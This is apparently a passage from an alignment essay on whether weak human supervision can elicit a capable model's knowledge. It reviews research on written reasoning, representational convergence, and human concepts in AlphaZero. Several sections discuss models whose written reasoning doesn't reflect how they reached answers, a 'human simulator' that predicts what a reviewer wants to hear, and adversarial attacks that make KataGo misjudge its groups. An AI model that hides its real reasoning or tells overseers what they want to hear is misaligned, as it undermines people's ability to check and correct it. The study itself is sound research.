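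This was an informal test with 24 prompts, but a more systematic one also found a large jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the models on competition maths problems without written reasoning. Astra could solve problems that take a person 30.9 minutes half the time, while Sol reached the same success rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Subramani doubts that this explains the whole jump, since his own questions were new. He suspects that Astra's design helps, because it runs its activations through layers repeatedly, which gives it several chances to look up a fact. He also points out that Astra fails on chains that a person who knew the facts could follow in under two minutes, so the half-hour figure doesn't apply to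 every kind of question.

A model can also use extra passes without writing anything meaningful. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of fairly easy competition problems right when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt added filler, such as a string of counting numbers, before the answer. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler. Newer models can therefore compute more without written reasoning, and a question that needed written reasoning in one generation may not need it in the next.

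### Letting the model reason first

Optimists respond to the factoring example by suggesting that the model do the factoring. Once it has written "83 × 97", the answer is in the text and very likely in the activations, and weak labels can be used to elicit the conclusion as usual. The supervisor doesn't need to know how to factor, and can check this particular answer by multiplying.

Written reasoning makes a large difference to what weak supervision recovers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, trained Llama 3 70B on solutions to school maths problems written by the much smaller Llama 3 8B. With written solutions, the student scored 75.2%, against a strong ceiling of 80.36%. With direct answers, it scored 13.64%, which was worse than its teacher, and the ceiling was only 30.93%. The strong ceiling is supposed to estimate what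 a model can do, but it fell by about 50 points when the model couldn't show its working.

The student's 75.2% was barely above the teacher's score of nearly 75%, a PGR of only 0.07. To raise the PGR, Shi and colleagues had the teacher solve each problem ten times and kept only the problems on which enough of its answers agreed. The trained student then answered the discarded problems, and they kept those on which its answers agreed with each other. Retraining the original strong model on both sets raised its accuracy to 81.5%, a PGR of 1.2. A PGR above 1 means that the weakly supervised student outperformed the "ceiling", the same model trained on correct solutions, so training on correct solutions hadn't brought out everything the model could do either.

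This result supports the reply, but it relied on final answers that a program can compare. It is easy to tell whether ten attempts at a sum agree, but ten assessments of a plan may differ in ways that are hard to score. The best level of agreement to require also varied between tasks, and finding it takes correct answers to test against.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) found that strong models improved substantially after training on long chains of reasoning from much weaker ones. The weak models presumably couldn't teach the strong ones much mathematics, so the training seems to have elicited a habit of working through problems in writing, which the strong models could then use better than their teachers.

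### Weak rewards for reasoning

Developers now train reasoning largely with reinforcement learning, so the more relevant question is what happens when the rewards are wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For a chosen share of the training problems, the researchers replaced the correct answer with the model's own most common wrong answer, so that the model was rewarded for giving it.

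Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science when up to 70% of the training answers were wrong. Llama models got worse when 50% were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. A small Qwen model specialised in maths gained 29.7 points on a standard maths test after training on only eight correctly labelled problems, while a Llama model gained 10.8 points.

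Eight problems are too few to teach a model mathematics, so the Qwen result is good evidence of elicitation. It may even show that the labels hardly matter for such a model. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. A supervisor can't rely on this effect, because a reward that improves the model whether or not it is correct can't steer the model towards what the supervisor wants.

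The Llama models learned their training problems faster than Qwen and gave more varied solutions, but in maths their written steps often didn't support their final answers, which they had largely memorised. The researchers then trained a Llama base model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions that included the full reasoning. This model improved under all three kinds of weak supervision they tried: few problems, wrong answers, and rewards for agreeing with its own majority answer. When the fine-tuning used only final solutions, the model mostly failed to improve.

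Weak rewards can elicit reasoning from a model that already reasons well in writing, and earlier training can prepare a model for this. But that training used 43,500 problems paired with reasoning that reached correct answers, and such examples would be hard to get in a field where nobody can check the answers.

Rewarding answers that match the model's own majority answer requires no labels, but without that kind of preparation it worked only for Qwen models specialised in maths. Another Qwen model improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output, which always matched the majority.

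### Training the model to answer directly

The optimists also suggest letting the model reason at length, then training it to give the same conclusions immediately. The answers would then be stored in the model or computed in one pass, so a probe could read them. AlphaGo Zero and the searchless chess network both learned in roughly this way, without people labeling any moves.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025) found that models can learn to answer multi-step questions without writing out the steps, but that this takes a lot of data. The direct answers can also be much worse than the reasoning they were trained on. AlphaGo Zero's network, for example, played much worse without the search it was trained to imitate. Some computations probably can't be shortened enough for a network to do them without intermediate steps.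 Nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers, so training on worked examples is unlikely to produce a network that can give the factors immediately.

Training the model to answer directly will also store the mistakes in its long reasoning, including any tendency to conclude what a reviewer would like to hear.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

If a conclusion is right, a supervisor who applies weak labels to it doesn't strictly need the reasoning before it to be an accurate record of how the model reached it. But when people can't check the work, they have to judge the conclusion mostly by that reasoning. The Llama models reached correct answers through steps that didn't justify them, and a supervisor who knew only the final answers would still have rewarded the models.

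Rahman and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it contains what is needed to justify the answer and is consistent with it. A model could meet this standard by reaching an answer internally and then writing a sound argument for it. Models as capable as Astra have more room to do this than less capable models. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra writes its reasoning in a compressed style, with more unclear phrases than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their written reasoning.

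### Questions the model never works out

Letting the model reason first helps only if it reasons about the supervisor's question. Suppose a model plans an upgrade of a hospital's computer network. To write the plan, it has to work out which machines depend on which and in what order to replace them, but not whether a failed backup on the second night would disconnect the monitors in intensive care. If nobody asks about that, the model may never compute the answer, in which case a probe couldn't find it.

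When people ask "is this plan safe?", the model will start a new piece of reasoning. It could trace what happens when each step fails, or predict what a reviewer would object to. The second approach is the human simulator again, and it is harder to rule out here. Christiano and colleagues had some hope for penalizing computing time, because an honest reporter could reuse what the model had already worked out. But if the model hasn't worked out whether the plan is safe, the honest reporter has to do all of that work itself, and predicting the reviewer's objections may well be quicker.

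The model may also have no settled answer to elicit. If asked ten times whether the plan is safe, it might answer yes six times, depending on the wording and on which risk it considers first. Its answers about 8051 might also vary if it reasons carelessly, but the number's factors settle which answers are right. Whether the plan is "safe" depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and the model may have no fixed position on either. Canavan and colleagues' methods were often about as confident on questions of opinion as on maths, so their confidence would not have revealed that an answer was unsettled.

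Part of the question has a factual answer. A capable model could work out whether the monitors lose their connection if the backup fails, and labels might elicit its conclusion. But the hospital has to decide how small the chance of that must be for the plan to be acceptable. The model can learn from labels where people draw that line, but it would then be learning something new, along with any mistakes the labellers make.

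## If models converge on the same representations, can people label the concepts in them?

People can label examples of a concept only if they can recognise it, at least roughly. A model might judge whether a plan is safe by using distinctions that nobody has ever drawn, and in that case letting it reason for longer wouldn't help the labellers. Optimists point out that separately trained models seem to organise the same inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, which suggests that the structure of the world leads them to certain concepts. People live in the same world, so they may well have those concepts too.

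Researchers dispute how much models' representations converge. Even if they converge substantially, we would still need a separate argument that people can label the concepts the models share.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and a good enough model of either would have to recover the objects behind them.

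They give three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to learn simple solutions, which should keep large networks from learning needlessly complex representations.

They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world. These learners judge how similar two observations are by how often they occur close together:

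$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \log\frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + \text{constant}$$

Suppose umbrellas appear in 10% of all scenes but in 50% of rainy ones. Rain makes an umbrella five times as likely, so the similarity of rain and umbrellas is log 5 plus the constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these frequencies are the same in pictures as in text, so a model of pictures and a model of text will learn the same similarities.

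Real pictures and sentences don't match up one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is very hard to convey in a photograph. They suggest that in such cases two models' representations can match only to the extent that their inputs share information.

### Counting shared neighbours

Two models may describe the same picture with different numbers of activations, so researchers can't compare the activations directly. They compare which inputs each model treats as similar. For each input *i*, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and its *k* nearest neighbours in model B, then average the overlap over all *n* inputs:

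$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here is an invented case with five animals and *k* = 2. One model has photos of the animals and the other has captions.

| Animal | Nearest photos | Nearest captions | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, fox | wolf, poodle | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | husky, fox | husky, fox | 2 of 2 |
| Fox | wolf, husky | wolf, husky | 2 of 2 |
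| Poodle | sheep, husky | husky, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| Sheep | poodle, husky | poodle, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is 0.7, only 0.2 above the *k*/(*n* − 1) = 0.5 that two unrelated models would average on such a small set. The score also doesn't measure distances, so it would stay the same if one model placed the husky very close to the wolf and the other placed it only slightly closer to the wolf than to the sheep.

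Huh and colleagues used *k* = 10. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photos and found that models that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Then they compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, even though most of these vision models had never been trained on text.

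The highest overlap was only 0.16, though chance would give about 0.01. On average, a picture and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. The researchers leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also tried a stricter measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs at once, and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind.

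### What the tests of 2026 found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. CKA, one of these scores, is higher when models use more activations per input. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models get more chances at a high score.

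To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then scored the shuffled data with the same procedure. If the best-match score is *s* and shuffled data rarely score above a threshold τ, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language-model capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that the overall arrangement converges.

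Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration itself can remove a trend. Suppose the raw best-match score rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.25. On the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. So nobody has yet shown whether the overall arrangement converges.

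Another test is more worrying for anyone who wants to label fine distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that with only 1,024 pictures, two models may choose the same neighbour because the collection has nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model might match a photo of a car to another car at the same angle, while a language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car. When they expanded the collection to 15 million captioned pictures, the overlap between the vision and language models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

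The overlap between pictures and text held steady when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the inputs, so that it grew with the collection. Models of pictures and models of text therefore seem to agree on broad categories and much less on the finer order within them. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change of scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. I don't think this is enough to support the optimistic view, which depends on agreement at the finer scale. A supervisor has to distinguish a program that follows its instructions from one that almost does, and both belong to the same broad category.

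Koepke and colleagues also reran the original comparison with newer language models. Models that scored higher on reasoning tests no longer matched the vision models more closely. But the study kept the vision models fixed, so those models may be limiting the match.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports wider agreement. The paper linked all the inputs with the shortest possible network of connections in each model, and found that better models had more of these links in common. The models agreed much less on the lengths of the links. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so this result adds less to the earlier measure than it appears to.

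### Similar models that are wrong

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 language models 800 reasoning problems and found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if models converge because they are getting closer to the truth.

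That result depends on the subject. It was clear for science questions and for questions about common misconceptions, but negligible for common sense. In maths it reversed, and the figures were 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed at it have to work alike, while in other subjects they can succeed in different ways.

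They also found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. These scores aren't corrected for model size, and CKA is unreliable when a model has many more activations than there are problems. But neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435. Models of similar design that read the same text will respond to it somewhat similarly before they have learned anything, and in this test training made them less similar. This effect can't easily explain the overlap between vision and language models, which receive different inputs. But because of it, a high similarity score between two language models is not evidence that either has learned the truth.

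Usama and Chang warn against using convergence as a safety argument, because models may fail in the same ways. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

Agreement also seems to be weakest where data are scarce. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that models converge because they learn the same attributes of objects, such as being red or being an animal. In their account, each model represents an object approximately as a weighted sum of a few attributes, but learns those attributes with some error. Models in their tests agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern was consistent with errors inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, which would make the error ten times as large for a word a hundred times rarer. Superhuman concepts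 will presumably be rare or missing in human text, so models that learn them from text may disagree about them more than about anything in these tests. Models could get the missing data from practice or experiment.

### From agreement to labels

The optimist treats three claims as one: that models agree with one another, that they agree with people, and that people can label what they agree on. An invented example shows why the first claim isn't enough.

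For example, two models might have learned from practice to detect a warning sign that no programmer has noticed. Of eight programs, numbers 1 to 4 have the sign, and both models group the programs into 1 to 4 and 5 to 8. With *k* = 3, each program's neighbours are the other three in its group, so the overlap between the models is 1, the highest possible.

People group the programs by tidiness. Programs 1, 2, 5 and 6 are tidy, and the rest are not. Each program then has only one neighbour that people and models agree on, so the overlap is 1/3, slightly below the 3/7 expected by chance. If people try to label the warning sign but can see only tidiness, their labels are right on programs 1, 2, 7 and 8 and wrong on the other four. Because they are right half the time, their labels give no information about the sign. Adding a thousand more models that all agree perfectly would not change this.

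Agreement between models and people isn't enough for labelling either. Neighbour overlap measures whether they group the same inputs together, but two people can agree that a pair of faces look alike without being able to label the feature that makes them alike. High overlap also doesn't show that the model has a simple feature for the concept, which a linear probe needs. Labelling doesn't strictly require convergence, since people who recognise a concept that one model represents can label it in that model even if no other model has it.

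Convergence is still indirect evidence. If very different systems all settle on the same concepts, something about the world probably makes those concepts useful, as the natural abstraction hypothesis says. But today's models aren't very different from one another, because they learn from text people wrote and pictures people chose to take. Huh and colleagues add that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that similarity between models doesn't determine what their representations are about. It suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task.

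### Do better models become more like people?

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts that if better models approach one ideal representation of reality, and human brains share it, better models should also match brain activity more closely.

Huh and colleagues cite some evidence in favour, including vision models that match brain recordings and people's judgments of visual similarity. They also found that language models trained only on text arranged 20 colour words in roughly the way people perceive the colours. This is impressive, but people see and talk about colours all the time.

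The more relevant evidence comes from tasks on which models match or outperform people, and some of it supports the opposite conclusion. One such task is predicting the next word. People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can use a language model's predictions to estimate reading times. They calculate each word's surprisal, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

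*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) reports that larger models predicted text better but human reading times worse. Among other errors, the larger models underestimated how long people spend on names. A large model has been trained on so many names that it can often predict one that would surprise an ordinary reader.

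This difference comes from how much the model has read and need not reflect a difference in concepts, since a well-informed person would also be less surprised by the names. More directly, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* that predictions from the earlier layers of large models matched human reading data as well as or better than those of smaller models. The large models still had human-like expectations, but their final output no longer showed them.

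Similarly, for years, vision models that recognised objects more accurately also predicted brain activity better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley et al., 2023) found that this had reversed. As accuracy on ImageNet increased, models became worse at predicting recordings from a part of the brain that recognises objects, and they relied on different parts of the picture from those people use. Linsley and colleagues reversed the effect by also training models to attend to the parts people find important. Accurate models therefore don't have to diverge from the brain, but increasing accuracy alone didn't remove the divergence.

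*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) compared vision models with people who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. How well a model matched their choices depended much more on its training data and objective than on its size, which made almost no difference. Fitting a linear transformation of the models' activations to some of the human choices improved the match substantially.

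I think this last result is the most useful of the group for a supervisor. It suggests that a model can organise the world differently from people and still contain much of the information needed to reproduce the human arrangement, and that human judgments can be used to extract it. That supports the optimists' second premise more directly than convergence does, although all the pictures showed ordinary objects.

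### Alien concepts

Chris Olah, a leading researcher on the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that models pass through a stage of having human-like concepts as they become more capable (Evan Hubinger, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, 2019). In his view, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are harder to interpret because their concepts are muddled. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more familiar. Beyond human ability, they become increasingly alien.

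If that is right, interpretability could improve for years and then get worse, and the improvement would be no evidence against the later decline. The conjecture did not include measurements of where the decline would begin. The vision results look a little like the start of such a decline, but features that differ from the brain's aren't necessarily hard for people to label. For example, a model might recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, which is an unreliable cue but an easy one to label.

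Counting shows that alien concepts are possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to divide 1,000 programs into two groups. A vocabulary of 30,000 words gives only about 10²²⁴ strings of fifty words, including nonsensical ones, so almost none of the divisions can be described in fifty words or fewer.

But the count includes every arbitrary division, and nearly all of them are useless for prediction. Training favours distinctions that help with many tasks and that the network can represent using little of its capacity, and some of those may be human concepts. The argument shows that many alien concepts are possible, but it doesn't show that any model uses one. The case for alien concepts is stronger for narrow systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a system with one special purpose may do best with shortcuts detached from reality, and they limit their argument to systems that perform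 well on many tasks.

There is also evidence that models develop human-like concepts without being trained to. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices from models about 1,854 objects. They summarised the choices with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and the objects clustered in ways that resembled human judgments. This counts against the view that models' concepts are alien from the start. But the models had learned from human data about familiar objects, so the study does little to test what Olah expects beyond human level.

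### Pointing to a concept without naming it

Many people can hear that a speaker has a foreign accent but can't say how they can tell. They could still sort a hundred recordings fairly accurately, and a model could learn the distinction from their labels. Weak supervision needs labels that are right often enough on the disputed cases, but it doesn't need a definition. Some concepts that seem alien because nobody can describe them may therefore be easy to supervise.

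People may not need to label many examples, either. Suppose a model has a million features that could explain the labels, and each wrong feature matches any given label half the time, independently of the other labels. After 20 correct labels, about one wrong feature will still fit all of them. After 30, the chance that any wrong feature still fits is only about one in a thousand. Real features overlap far more than this, and real labels contain mistakes, so the number of labels needed in practice will be larger.

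The examples can also come from the model. It could show people cases that its feature groups together, and they might learn to recognise the pattern. Chess grandmasters have learned some of AlphaZero's concepts from example positions. A model might also describe a distinction in words, but a fluent description could fit a similar, familiar concept instead of the one the model uses. People can check either method by sorting new cases themselves and comparing their answers with the model's feature. If the answers match well, people have learned to recognise the model's distinction, but they may still not know whether it is the right one to act on.

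If people still can't sort the cases after seeing many examples, they can't label the concept directly. They would instead have to run the eight programs and label which ones crash. Training on those labels might find the warning sign, but only if the sign predicts crashes better than the model's other features do. This method also works only for programs that people can safely let crash.

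## What do chess and Go programs that surpass people show?

In chess and Go, programs surpass every human player, but people can still check most of their answers. For chess, strong engines supply nearly correct answers, and published tables give the exact result of perfect play for positions with few pieces left. These games are therefore a good place to test whether a superhuman system uses concepts that people have or could learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which plays chess better than any person when it uses search, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. If its network represents human chess concepts, pretraining leakage can't be the reason.

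### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's network, like AlphaGo Zero's, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the game's result. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in this network, without the search. Some of the concepts were parts of the scoring formula of the engine Stockfish 8, whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into numbers. The researchers wrote another 116, for features such as pinned pieces.

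They trained the probes on positions from human games, for every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. For a concept with a numerical value, the score was

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{the probe's squared error}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

so a perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. As baselines they trained probes on the raw board and on an untrained network.

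McGrath and colleagues' 2021 preprint reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75 from about the tenth of the network's 20 layers onwards. The probes also accurately predicted whether a player could capture the enemy queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move. The network therefore looks ahead a little even without search.

For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. The researchers also measured how much each concept contributed to the network's estimate of the game's result. Material (the value of each side's pieces) and space mattered first. King safety, threats and mobility mattered substantially only from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between successive versions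 and gave a similar account. In his account, the version from step 16,000 evaluated material crudely. The version from step 32,000 beat it in all 100 games but still underestimated attacks on the king.

Accuracy was fairly low for other concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats and many pawn concepts, and close to zero for a few. Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the later layers as AlphaZero improved. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the network lacks a concept, because the researchers penalised probes for using many activations, which may have lowered accuracy for pawn concepts in particular. AlphaZero may also value threats differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues add that high accuracy doesn't prove that the network has the concept, since the probe may have found something correlated with it.

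The later layers could still contain alien concepts. Accuracy typically stopped rising after about layer 10, and when the researchers broke down the activations without human labels, most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

Separate training runs developed the human concepts in much the same way but didn't always choose the same moves. In one well-known opening position, experts consider two replies about equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two strongly favored the other.

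This is some of the best evidence for the optimists' second premise, that the concepts people need are present in a form training can access. It is much weaker evidence for the third, that weak labels will select those concepts, because a program computed every label exactly.

The probe for Stockfish's overall score may have corrected some flaws in its labels. Those labels came from Stockfish's formula, which is a poor guide to who is winning in the middle of an exchange of pieces, because Stockfish relies on its search to work out how the exchange ends. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe differed most from the formula. In all 12 where the probe rated White's position more highly than the formula did, White could take Black's queen, so the probe was probably closer to the truth. This resembles the misfit bound, where a student improves by failing to reproduce its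 teacher's mistakes. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers selected positions with large differences and didn't score the probe against the true value of each position.

### Looking for concepts people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. A journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives fuller results.

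They first checked for signs that AlphaZero's network held knowledge missing from human play. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. On the raw board, the human games spanned slightly more, 730 against 728, so AlphaZero's higher count doesn't seem to come from more varied positions. But the count doesn't measure how much each direction affects play, so the extra 412 directions only hint at superhuman knowledge.

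Next they extracted candidate concepts. They chose positions where the finished network preferred a different move from a slightly weaker version saved earlier in training, which should favour knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late. For each position, AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and other lines it rejects. A candidate concept is a vector *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfies

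$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t$$

where *z⁺* stands for the activations along the preferred line and *z⁻* for those along a rejected one. The preferred line must therefore contain at least as much of the concept throughout. (For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.) Other positions that satisfy the same condition serve as examples of the concept.

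The first of two filters kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to an earlier version of itself. The student was the latest saved version that chose the same move as the finished network on fewer than 20% of a concept's examples. The researchers trained it to imitate the finished network on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

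The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from the main directions in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error no matter how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates survived both filters.

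### Teaching the grandmasters

The four players were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on a different set of three or four concepts. They spent two hours on puzzles, an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed the wrong reasoning.

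| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since gains and losses this uneven across 13 concepts imply at least 0.3. The average would still be clearly above zero, but by many fewer standard errors.

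All four players studied the solutions, so there was no untaught group for comparison. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

In a puzzle for one of the concepts the players had to learn, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White's queen sacrifice to work several moves later. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but this use of it was unfamiliar. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards. For another concept, which involved playing for space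 while a pawn down, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying but missed its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster probably hadn't learned that concept.

The result supports the idea that people can learn to recognise a concept from examples before anyone has named it. Some of the best players in the world chose AlphaZero's move in a quarter of these puzzles before studying, and nearly half the time after an hour of study. The result also shows that expert labels can often be wrong where a concept matters most. Training a model on the players' original choices could have selected the wrong concept, especially if they all preferred the same natural-looking move.

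The players could trust AlphaZero's solutions because playing out a position shows whether a plan works. In weak supervision, people have to judge a model's answers before they know whether to trust them.

### What the filters removed

Schut and colleagues removed concepts that AlphaZero couldn't teach to an earlier version of itself, so their study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. It shows that people could probably learn some of the remaining concepts. The result could be the same even if people couldn't learn many of AlphaZero's concepts, because the filter might have removed those before the grandmasters saw them.

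But the 97.6% figure doesn't estimate how much knowledge is unteachable. Schut and colleagues attribute it to how they chose the student, so many of the rejected concepts may have been ones that earlier versions already knew. The student also had the same network design as its teacher, so a concept it learns easily could still be very hard for a person. The search covered only concepts that a single sparse vector can represent, not more complicated ones.

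### What Go players learned

Evidence from Go covers many more players but gives less detail about what they learned. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that professionals made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. They also played more novel moves, which may explain part of the improvement.

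*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that seeing a program's reasoning helps players, while seeing only its moves may not help much. This fits the chess study, in which the grandmasters saw the lines AlphaZero had calculated as well as its moves. Both Go studies compare play at different times, so other changes in how professionals trained could have contributed.

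The 2020 study rates human decisions by how close they come in quality to the program's. This is reasonable in most positions, but where the program is wrong, a player who copied its mistake would appear to have improved.

### Positions that superhuman programs misjudge

Superhuman Go programs do make such mistakes, and people can easily see some of them. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that leads KataGo, one of the strongest programs, to form a ring of stones. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack works even when KataGo's search visits possible positions 10 million times before each move. One of the paper's authors, a strong Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's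 help.

KataGo's developer then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped but did not solve the problem. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer added more positions, but another attacker still won 56% against the May 2024 version, even with a much deeper search. These attacks used differently shaped rings, which the paper describes as easy for a person to handle correctly.

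The optimistic argument assumes that a model needs the relevant concept to perform its task. KataGo evidently needs some concept of whether a group is safe, but it can beat people with one that works in the positions that usually arise. That concept can still be wrong in positions that an opponent sets up deliberately. Weak labels that perfectly elicited KataGo's judgment of safety would also elicit these errors.

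The repeated repairs also show that a concept learned from familiar cases may not extend reliably to new ones. After training on some rings, KataGo still could not reliably judge all rings, even though the winner of each game was clear.

### From games to language models

Concepts like honesty and safety are harder to supervise than anything in these games. The rules of chess are fixed, and every finished game has an agreed result. Researchers can define a pinned pawn exactly and compute a label for any position, but no program can compute whether an answer is honest or a plan is safe enough.

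In one respect, though, AlphaZero is a harder test than a language model, because it had no human text from which to learn people's concepts. Probes still recovered many of those concepts. A language model is trained on text in which people use words such as "honest", so it should be more likely to represent something close to what people mean by them.

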